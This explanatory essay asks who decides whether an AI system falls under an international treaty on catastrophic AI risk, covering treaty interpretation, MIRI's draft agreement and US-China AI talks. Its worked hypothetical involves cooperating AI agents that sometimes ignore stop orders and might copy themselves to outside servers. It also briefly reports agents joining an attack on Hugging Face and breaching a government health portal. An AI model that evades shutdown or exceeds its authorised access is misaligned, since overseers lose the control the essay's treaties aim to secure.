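# Who decides whether an AI system falls under an international agreement on catastrophic risk

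## What it means to decide whether a system is covered

A treaty's scope is the set of things to which its obligations apply. A treaty on catastrophic AI risk would need to define the AI systems it covers. No such treaty is in force, though drafts exist. Developers will keep building systems that the drafters never saw, and someone will have to decide whether each one fits the definition. The member states could decide together, or they could give that power to a panel of scientists, the treaty's permanent staff or a court. The choice matters because a treaty's scope can grow without a formal change to its text, and a state may then have more obligations than it thought it had accepted.

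Suppose a treaty covers "any AI system that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm through loss of human control". An annex adds a presumption that the treaty covers any system trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer trains a model below this threshold, then runs several hundred copies of it as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents divide the work, exchange messages and correct each other's mistakes. (Groups of this size exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.) The developer's home state says that the treaty does not apply, and another party, the objecting state, says that it does. Is the group "an AI system", and does it pose the risk the treaty describes?

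### Fact, interpretation and amendment

The two states are arguing about at least two things, and perhaps three. The first is what the group of agents can do, including whether they can copy themselves to outside servers and how often, if ever, they carry on after an operator orders them to stop. These are questions of fact, which evaluators answer with tests. The second is what the agreement's words mean, which is a question of interpretation. The states disagree about whether "an AI system" includes a group and how probable a catastrophe has to be before the risk is "serious". The third may be whether to amend the agreement, or formally change its text, because someone will probably propose better wording, such as a threshold that also counts the computation spent on running agents.

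A body that does one of these jobs well may have no authority to do the others. An engineer who can measure how often agents ignore a stop order has no special authority to interpret the phrase "an AI system". A court can rule on what the phrase means, but it cannot run the tests and has not been asked to rewrite the annex. A meeting of all the parties might be able to adopt a new annex, but the vote would not change what the agents can do.

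In practice the jobs are hard to keep apart, because a finding of fact can settle what the treaty means. Suppose the treaty has a scientific panel that can only find facts, and that a single agent evades a stop order in 1 trial out of 2,000 while the full group does so in 1 out of 20 (these numbers are invented too). If the panel tests the group and reports that "the system poses a serious risk", it has decided that the group is the right unit and that 1 in 20 is serious. If it tests only single agents and reports no serious risk, it has decided that the single agent is the right unit and that 1 in 2,000 is not serious. The second decision is harder to notice because there is no group result for anyone to see.

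*Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012), a commentary on that convention, points out that anyone who applies a legal rule must already have some understanding of its scope. The panel could limit the influence of its own understanding by reporting both rates and keeping the word "system" out of its findings, but it would still have chosen which tests to run.

### Why consent makes the difference matter

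The difference between interpreting a treaty and amending it matters to states because they consent to each in a different way. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 40, unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that agree to it. The original text still governs relations between those parties and any party that declines. So if the parties amended the treaty to name agent groups, the home state could decline the amendment, and its developer could lawfully keep running the agents.

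The parties don't have to accept an interpretation of a treaty separately, because it is presented as what they already agreed to. If a body with the necessary authority reads "an AI system" to include groups of agents, the home state has the new duty immediately. To that state, this can look like an amendment made without ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty.

The objecting state can also fairly complain that if every new way of building AI requires an amendment, a developer can avoid the treaty by building the same capability in a form the text does not name. If the home state then refuses the amendment, a danger that crosses borders would be lawful in some member states and forbidden in others.

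No sharp test separates interpreting a treaty from amending it. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists whose draft articles preceded the Vienna Convention, presumes that when the parties agree on a reading, or settle into a practice in applying the treaty, they intend to interpret it and not to amend it. The Commission accepted that such a reading may widen the range of possible meanings, but said that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. A reading that enlarges a treaty's reach is therefore not necessarily an amendment. Counting several hundred cooperating copies of one model as "an AI system" is at least arguable as interpretation, but the same can't be argued for reading the annex's threshold as half the printed number, because a number leaves very little to interpret.

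### How an interpreter reads the words

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out the method for interpreting a treaty. According to the International Law Commission, these articles also apply as customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined the Convention. An interpreter must proceed in good faith and starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms.

**Ordinary meaning.** The term "AI system" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions descend from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and that the boundary between a model and a system remains unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while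 a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, the agent group could be one system, made up of a single model surrounded by message channels and tools. But each agent also has a model and an interface, so the group could equally be several hundred systems. The proposal distinguishes models from systems but does not settle how to count systems, which is the issue in the treaty dispute.

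Developers have reasons to count in whichever way suits them. Sun and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, answered privacy regulators by arguing that its algorithm and its database were separate technical components. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, a split that the paper attributes mainly to differences in privacy law. Even so, the developer of the agent group could make a similar argument.

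**Context.** Article 31 requires the interpreter to read the terms alongside the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and certain agreements and instruments made when the treaty was concluded. In the invented case, the annex helps the home state a little. It measures training, and developers train models, so the drafters may have had individual models in mind. The objecting state has a good reply, which is that the annex presumes coverage above the threshold but does not address systems below it. If everything below were exempt, the general words about serious risk would have no effect.

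The treaty's object and purpose is to prevent catastrophe caused by loss of human control, and a group of agents that ignores stop orders is a fairly central example of what its drafters feared. The home state can answer that the parties also meant to leave other AI alone, which is why they confined the treaty to catastrophic risk. The objecting state probably has the stronger argument if the test results are bad, but not if they are mild.

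**Later agreement and practice.** The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application. If all the parties had endorsed a statement at their third annual meeting that coordinated agents running on one model count as one system, that would nearly decide the case. In the International Law Commission's view, such an agreement need not be legally binding, as long as it reflects a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. The interpreter must also consider later practice in applying the treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement on meaning. Listing agent groups in yearly declarations might meet that test if every party had done it. If only some parties had, their conduct could serve only as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32.

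**Other relevant rules.** The interpreter must also consider any relevant rule of international law that applies between the parties. If the same states had joined another AI treaty that defined "AI system" to include linked agents, that definition would have to be considered. One country's domestic statute would not qualify.

Under the last paragraph of Article 31, if the parties intended a term to have a special meaning, such as a technical one, that meaning prevails over the ordinary one. A negotiators' glossary defining "system" would be the obvious evidence of that intention.

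**Preparatory work.** After applying Article 31, an interpreter may turn under Article 32 to the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. These materials may confirm a meaning already reached, but they may determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If one delegation had proposed adding "or group of systems" and later withdrawn the words, the home state would say that the negotiators rejected the idea, while the objecting state would say that they thought the addition unnecessary. In *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Duncan Hollis suspects that most lawyers look at the record anyway, cite it when it helps them and stress its subsidiary status when it doesn't.

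The order above follows the text and does not rank the items. The International Law Commission describes interpretation as "a single combined operation" in which no item within Article 31 has automatic priority. The weight of each item depends on the treaty and the provision, but the Commission denies that this leaves interpreters free to pick whichever suits them. Some treaty terms can also change their meaning as the world changes. Lawyers call reading a term this way evolutionary interpretation, and a reader who applies it to "AI system" can more easily argue that the agreement covers the agents.

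The rules exclude some bad arguments and give both sides a common vocabulary, but a careful lawyer could still write a respectable opinion for either state.

### Who reads the treaty when nobody has the job

By default, each party reads the treaty for itself. Hollis, in the same Opinio Juris post, takes the idea from the jurist Leo Gross, who called it auto-interpretation. States can agree on one authentic reading, or authorise an organisation or tribunal to issue one. They have usually done neither, so incompatible readings can coexist indefinitely.

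Where no central body has the power to apply international law, states also establish the facts themselves and assess them under the law, as *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts* describes. In the invented case, the home state and the objecting state may therefore each run their own tests on the agents and draw their own legal conclusions, and neither state's conclusion binds the other state. But an interpretation that all the parties adopt together has the same legal value as the rule it interprets, according to *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (2016).

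A state that interprets the treaty for itself must still do so in good faith. But if the two states continue to disagree about the agents, they may end up in dispute over the treaty itself. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach. If one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may invoke it as a ground for suspending its own obligations. A material breach of a treaty against catastrophic AI risk could well have that effect. The objecting state might therefore notify the others that it intends to suspend its own limits on AI development. The home state, which sees no breach, would regard that suspension as the first violation.

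Any central authority over coverage must therefore come from a grant by the parties, in the treaty or afterwards. Even a grant may not settle how far a ruling applies. Hollis gives the example of how the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, interpreted a treaty duty to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The United States apparently accepted that interpretation as authoritative for certain named Mexican nationals, but the US Supreme Court thought the international court had misread the treaty and gave its own interpretation for everyone else. Similarly, a clause saying that a court may interpret the AI treaty would leave open whether a ruling on one developer's agent group also applies to the next developer's.

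### Why disputes over coverage are likely

Experience with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose name for AI with something like human breadth of ability, gives some reason to doubt that the parties would agree in most cases on whether a system is covered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts prominent definitions of AGI by whether they are based on performance on tasks, the replacement of paid workers, a position on a scale of levels, human psychological test batteries, or how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills.

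The paper then applied each definition to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-performance definition could support it. On the scale of levels, the systems that had been assessed ranked as "Emerging", the first level. The psychological test batteries showed serious deficits in long-term memory. On the skill-learning benchmark, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of problems that people find easy. The worker-replacement definition could not settle the claim without evidence from the labour market. Two of the definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system even though both compare it with a well-educated adult.

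The paper is a preprint whose single author chose and scored the definitions himself, and no independent rater has repeated the scoring. Its evidence on AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems would score differently. If a system passed every test, there would be no more argument about whether it was covered, but treaty disputes will mostly concern borderline systems, for which the result depends on the choice of test.

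The phrase in the invented treaty leaves at least as much unstated as "AGI" does, including how probable the harm must be, over what period, and whether the evaluator tests the agents with their safeguards switched on. Aguilera Briones also observes that a definition can reasonably tolerate false alarms if it is meant to trigger early protection, but not if it is meant to support public verdicts. A scope clause in a catastrophic-risk treaty has to serve both purposes. A state that fears the agents will want a reading that tolerates false alarms, and the state that hosts their developer will want one that does not.

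Money can depend on these definitions too, as it did between OpenAI and Microsoft. By public accounts, their partnership terms from 2019 let OpenAI determine when it had reached AGI, which would affect Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones. The public documents don't include a reason, so outsiders can't conclude that the AGI trigger had failed. Still, the two companies changed how the threshold worked between them twice within seven years, even though they shared a commercial interest and needed only each other's agreement.

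## Who decides in existing AI drafts and talks

The fullest draft of a treaty against catastrophic AI risk comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. The researchers offer the text as an illustration and accept that governments currently lack the will to adopt it. The draft is still useful here because they had to specify who decides what the agreement covers.

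The parties form a coalition, but two organs hold nearly all the power. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can expand. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall. The other parties get a review conference every three years and can join some of the Council's discussions if it picks them.

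### What the MIRI draft covers

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can apply that test to a system before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on capability, but they concede that no one can yet predict with confidence what a new system will be able to do. Their draft therefore bases its limits on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

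The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits "post-training" above 10^23 FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse, while smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned its training.

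Article II(2) connects these numbers to the definition of superintelligence. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation from the technical body, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". For example, if a company trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without authorisation, no one would have to prove that it wanted to build superintelligence, and the draft gives the company no way to rebut the assumption. Because of this assumption, the training could also fall under Article XII, which lets a party take "protective actions" against prohibited activities aimed at developing superintelligence. These actions can include military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

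The company could have avoided all this by getting an exemption first. The technical body can grant exemptions from the main prohibition, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other use the Director-General deems safe. Any Council member can veto an exemption.

Article II(3) is much looser. It defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, and leaves the details to later articles. The scope of the term "may be elaborated and modified through the operation of the Agreement", as well as through the work of the technical body. Article II(3) names no body, vote or procedure for changes made through "the operation of the Agreement", so a state could argue that a few years of inspections had widened the term without anyone deciding to widen it. This matters most for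 challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, because credible information about dangerous AI activities is enough to justify a request. The authority for protective actions is somewhat tighter, since it depends on a violation of particular articles.

The several hundred cooperating agents in the invented dispute would not count towards any threshold under Article IV of the draft. That article limits training, which the draft defines as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and running copies of a finished model changes no parameters. If the agents were looking for better ways to train AI, the draft's restrictions on research would probably apply to them. Otherwise, the objecting state would have to rely on Article II(3) or show that the group already met the definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework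 concentrates on training and that controls on running models would be more invasive.

New training methods face a stricter rule. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. If a developer invents a method the drafters didn't foresee, these runs can't use it until the body adds it to the list, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. This is probably the draft's most useful provision for unforeseen systems. It doesn't cover methods that need less than 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues expect that a new approach needing far fewer chips would force an update of the agreement.

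### Who can change the limits

Under Article III, the Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards. The Executive Council needs consensus for every proactive decision, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft is less clear about whether a change takes effect if no one objects. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Article XIV has it "change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects. If the body lowered a threshold and China didn't respond, American officials would cite Article XIV to argue that the new threshold applied, while a Chinese developer would cite Article III to argue that it still needed approval.

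If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose evaluators find dangerous abilities in a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the main limit to 10^23. If the developer's home state sits on the Council, it can restore the old limit by withholding its approval for thirty days.

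It may not have to wait, because the emergency change is itself a decision of the technical body and the general veto has no exception for emergencies. But nothing in the clause stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day thirty-one, which would make a temporary power permanent. A finished treaty would have to settle both points.

The Council also decides on amendments. It circulates them to all parties with an explanation, but they take effect as soon as the Council members agree. Any other party may recommend an amendment, but the Council may ignore it. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rule on amendments, as this one does. By joining, a state such as Brazil or India would consent to later expansions, and if it disliked one, it could only withdraw. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that the agreement can respond faster when fewer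 parties have to approve a change.

The distinction between a technical change and an amendment also matters much less under this arrangement, because the United States and China control both routes. Article XIV reserves "fundamental revisions" for amendment, and lawyers could argue at length about which revisions are fundamental, but other parties would gain little by winning the argument.

### The research clause and its missing cross-reference

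Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body, in which every party has a representative, interprets these categories and answers questions from researchers. It can also change the definition of restricted research "in accordance with the process described in Article III".

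However, Article III lists Articles IV, V, VI, VII, IX and X as the provisions that the technical body can change by the ordinary route. Article VIII appears only in the emergency clause. Read literally, the text lets the Director-General move the boundary of restricted research for thirty days but provides no ordinary procedure for moving it permanently.

A state that wanted wide controls would call the omission of Article VIII from the list a mistake. It could argue that Article VIII would otherwise refer to a process that doesn't exist, that an earlier draft included it in the list, and that, according to the commentary on Article XIII, changes to research definitions should go through Article III. A state that wanted narrow controls would reply that the drafters removed Article VIII from the list, so they must have wanted any permanent change to require an amendment. The first argument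 is stronger, mainly because of the commentary. The practical difference is small in this version, since the Council would have to agree either way. But in a treaty where amendments needed every party's consent, such an omission could decide whether a new field of research was covered.

### What the veto does to the scope

Under the consensus rule, the United States and China must both consent to raise a threshold, just as they must to lower one. They must also both consent to approve an extra exemption if a member objects. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. The drawback is that either government could keep a class of large models restricted for everyone, even if later evidence showed those models to be harmless.

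A deadlock therefore leaves the text unchanged while its effect weakens. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that used to need 9 × 10^24, so the same threshold would permit considerably more capable models. The draft restricts research partly to slow this trend. If the restrictions work badly, a member that wants looser rules can get them by refusing to update the threshold.

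Under the whitelist, disagreement has the opposite effect. If the two governments can't agree on a new technique, it stays off the list and larger runs can't use it. The same veto can therefore narrow the agreement's effective reach over computation while keeping its reach over methods wide, depending only on how the drafters wrote each clause.

### How a dispute would run

Article XI lets any party raise a concern about another, including about an "ambiguous" situation. If the objecting state suspects that the agents are doing restricted research, it notifies the home state and copies in the Director-General and the Council. The home state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, allows up to ten days. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly,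 and they think even five days may be too long.

An objecting state that is not satisfied with the answer can ask the Council to help adjudicate and clarify the matter. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also approve a challenge inspection by consensus, after which the home state has 24 hours to open the site. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the home state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council.

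Under this clause, the United States or China can block the inspection and the finding when it is the home state, because Article XI does not require a Council member to step aside in its own case. If the home state is Canada, it has no vote and two other governments decide.

No court can review their decisions. The commentary mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to refer cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but the draft's Article XI gives the court no role. A real treaty could easily give it one.

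The final difficulty is that a party need not wait for the Council. Under Article XII it may take protective actions, which can include bombing a data centre, on "credible evidence" of a prohibited activity, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The drafters hope states will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The draft therefore returns to auto-interpretation on the most dangerous question.

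### The earlier version with a conference of all parties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the predecessor to MIRI's draft, proposes quite different institutions. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters warn that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. Their treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, a technical secretariat and an executive council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on that council but no veto.

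| Decision | Version published with the book | MIRI's November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing thresholds and technical definitions | Secretariat proposes, council majority approves | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Changing the definition of restricted research | Same route as thresholds | Unclear, because the ordinary route omits it |
| Granting exemptions from the training limits | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, subject to the same veto |
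| Amending the main text | Every party must accept | Council members alone, by consensus |
| Allowing a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Agency silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |

In the earlier version, each party has one vote in the conference, which can adopt and revise annexes only when the council recommends it. The conference's control over scope is also limited because the FLOP thresholds are in the main text, where the secretariat and a council majority can change them. The exact definition of an AI chip would go in an annex, which seems to leave it to the conference, but another article lets the secretariat change "specific definitions" with the council's approval. The book version doesn't specify which procedure takes precedence.

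If Council members fail to reach consensus on these definitions within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six votes could be enough to bring a new class of training run under the ban, even if the United States voted against it. In the November version, the other states could not outvote the United States, so it could block a change even if all of them supported it.

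MIRI's later draft presents the smaller council as reflecting geopolitical reality, and neither large power seems likely to accept the six-vote rule. But the majority system would make it easier for an agreement to keep up with new technology, because the state that hosts the leading developers, and so has the most to lose from a wider scope, can't block an expansion alone.

The two versions also differ in how much they leave to be decided. The book version restricts research into any AI paradigm "beyond machine learning", the family of methods in which systems learn from data. It would cover a wholly new approach from the first day, and the argument would be about whether to exempt it. The November version restricts such research only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. This leaves more harmless research unrestricted, but someone has to judge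 each case.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far given much weaker powers to the bodies they have created. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is not limited to catastrophic risk. Its Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret and apply it. A recommendation does not bind a party that disagrees, though it would make disagreeing more awkward.

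The United States and China, the two states that MIRI would put in charge, have agreed on less than that. Before their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an American proposal for mutual alerts. The alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry afterwards announced a bilateral "communication channel for AI incidents" and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

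The White House gave a similar account but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. It claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The governments probably mean the same technology, but if the arrangement became a treaty, a lawyer could ask whether "super intelligence" leaves out the ordinary systems that "AI" includes.

Neither government published a definition of an incident. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, noted that the announcement also did not say what information each side would share. Specialists have since suggested what should count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either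 country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks using AI and accidents during research.

These ideas can lead to different answers about the same event. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's test immediately. It would have met Chan's only if serious harm followed, and the two governments might not have known for weeks whether it had.

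For now, the government that learns of an incident decides whether to report it. That is less of a problem for a hotline than for a ban, because an unnecessary call does little harm. A government also has some reason to call early, because if its developer's agents get into the other side's power grid and it says nothing, the incident could look like an attack. But it may be too embarrassed to call, or may not know about the incident. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Whether an incident is reported over the hotline could therefore depend on what the company considers serious.

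Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific outcome was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A system that picks targets for a minor strike falls under the first statement but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in the written statements from the talks, which would normally show the agreed wording.

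The meeting produced little on civilian AI that anyone could apply to a particular system. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump spoke in favour of safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The reported outcomes included no definition of an incident either. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

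## Decisions by the treaty parties meeting together

Most large treaties provide for a regular meeting of all member states, usually called a conference of the parties. In the dispute over the several hundred cooperating agents, the objecting state could ask this meeting for an interpretive decision, which explains what an existing provision means without changing the text. The meeting might decide that "an AI system" includes agents that run on one model and coordinate their work. Whether the decision would bind the home state depends on the powers the treaty gives the meeting, and often on whether the home state agreed.

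### How a meeting adopts an interpretation

One or more parties usually draft the proposed decision, and the treaty's permanent staff circulate it. A smaller body, such as an executive council or a scientific group, may examine it first and recommend it to the full meeting. Most meetings then seek consensus, meaning the chair announces the decision and no state formally objects. If that fails, some treaties allow a vote. The staff publish the result as a numbered decision with a report of the session, and a state that dislikes it can put its reasons on the record. A court that later interprets the treaty can use that record to check whether all the parties agreed.

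A few treaties expressly authorize a meeting of the parties to interpret them. Such an interpretation gets its force from the treaty, so it can bind a state that voted against it. Many other treaties give the meeting only a general power to review how the treaty is working. Under Article 7 of the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, the conference of the parties reviews implementation and makes the decisions needed to promote it, but the article does not authorize it to issue binding interpretations.

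According to Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a conference decision can have legal effects if the treaty explicitly authorises them, or if the decision amounts to a subsequent agreement on the treaty's meaning. A decision made under a general power can therefore still affect what a treaty means if it records an agreement among the parties.

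### The test without an express power

The International Law Commission set out the test for the second route in Conclusion 11 of its 2018 conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). The effect of a conference decision depends first on the treaty and the meeting's rules of procedure. The decision counts as a subsequent agreement only "in so far as it expresses agreement in substance between the parties" about the treaty's meaning, regardless of its form or the procedure for adopting it.

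The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but its main prohibition does not specify which victims it covers. At their 1991 review conference, the parties specified that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans. The International Law Commission cites this to support its view that a conference decision can embody a subsequent agreement.

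The International Court of Justice had already applied much the same test in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia had sued Japan for killing whales under a treaty exception for scientific research. Australia relied partly on resolutions discouraging this practice from the International Whaling Commission, in which every party has a seat. Such a recommendation needs only a simple majority (*Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*). The Court accepted that a recommendation may help to interpret the treaty if the parties adopt it by consensus or unanimously. But many of these resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were not a subsequent agreement.

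The resolutions still had some effect. The Court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission, so Japan had to give due regard to recommendations to consider non-lethal methods. Japan showed little evidence of doing so, which counted against its programme, and the Court ruled that the programme fell outside the exception. A home state that votes against a decision on agent groups could be in a similar position. The decision would not establish what "an AI system" means, but the state might have to explain why it had ignored the decision.

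In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the test to decisions that no party had blocked. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court in March 2023 what international law requires states to do about climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding answer to a legal question, though states and other courts tend to take it seriously.

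The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Later conference decisions changed what the agreement required without amending its text. The Court treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary goal, relying on decisions from Glasgow in 2021 and from the first global stocktake in 2023, which it classed as subsequent agreements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm reads the 1.5°C figure as now a legal benchmark for assessing a state's other duties under the agreement, rather than just an aspiration.

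A government could reasonably complain that it joined the consensus at Glasgow to encourage more ambition, not to settle a point of law. The Court would presumably answer that the parties repeated the commitment in clear terms and that none of them objected. Governments seem to have become more careful since the opinion. IUCN (2026) reported that language about the opinion became one of the new "red lines" in the negotiations at the next climate conference, in Belém in November 2025. This doesn't prove any state rejected the 1.5°C reading, since the opinion covered much else. But once delegates know that a court may treat their conference texts as agreements about law, they have a reason to contest phrases they used to accept.

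### Why consensus may hide a disagreement

Consensus only requires that no state formally objects. A state may stay quiet because it is isolated, because it got something it wanted in another part of the deal, or because it thinks the text has no legal effect. UN lawyers have advised that a state may join a consensus and still declare that it does not accept the substance of the text.

In 2002, the president of a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity declared guiding principles on invasive species adopted without a vote, although Australia had formally objected. A footnote to the decision records that "one representative" thought the meeting could not legitimately adopt the text this way. Whether or not the rules of procedure allowed it, the parties plainly did not agree on the substance.

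In 2011, the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste settled a dispute over how many ratifications an amendment needed, which the treaty had left ambiguous. They decided by consensus to require ratification by three-fourths of the states that had been parties when the amendment was adopted. Japan joined the consensus but had the meeting's report record that it preferred another method of counting and accepted this one "only in this particular instance". It would therefore be hard to claim that Japan had accepted the method in general.

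Some decisions are not meant to interpret the treaty. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention once listed taxes and licence fees as ways to pay for regulating tobacco products. At most, they agreed that each option was compatible with the treaty. If the parties to the AI treaty adopted "options for monitoring groups of agents", the home state could say that it had endorsed useful practices without accepting that the treaty required any of them.

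### Ocean fertilisation as a form of dumping

The London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol control the dumping of waste at sea. Their drafters were not thinking of ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2007, a company called Planktos proposed to do this. The treaties' scientific groups issued a statement of concern in June, and in November the parties endorsed it and agreed that their work covered the practice, according to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*. (The IMO, or International Maritime Organization, is the UN's shipping agency and provides the staff for both treaties.)

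Ocean fertilisation was hard to classify because both treaties define dumping as disposal, and a company that spreads iron to grow plankton isn't trying to get rid of the iron. The definition also excludes placing matter in the sea for a purpose other than mere disposal, as long as this isn't contrary to the treaty's aims. In a 2008 resolution, the parties agreed that the treaties cover ocean fertilisation. They treated legitimate scientific research as placement for another purpose, but said that states should consider any other fertilisation contrary to the treaties' aims. A commercial project would therefore not qualify for the exclusion.

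This is a good argument because it applies a condition already in the text to something the drafters hadn't foreseen. But the resolution did not create a firm prohibition. When the parties asked the IMO's legal office in 2011 about the procedure for an interpretive resolution, the office advised that even a decision by consensus would not necessarily bind every party. The International Law Commission later found a mistake in the office's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion. An interpreter must give such a resolution appropriate weight, but may still decide that other evidence supports a different meaning.

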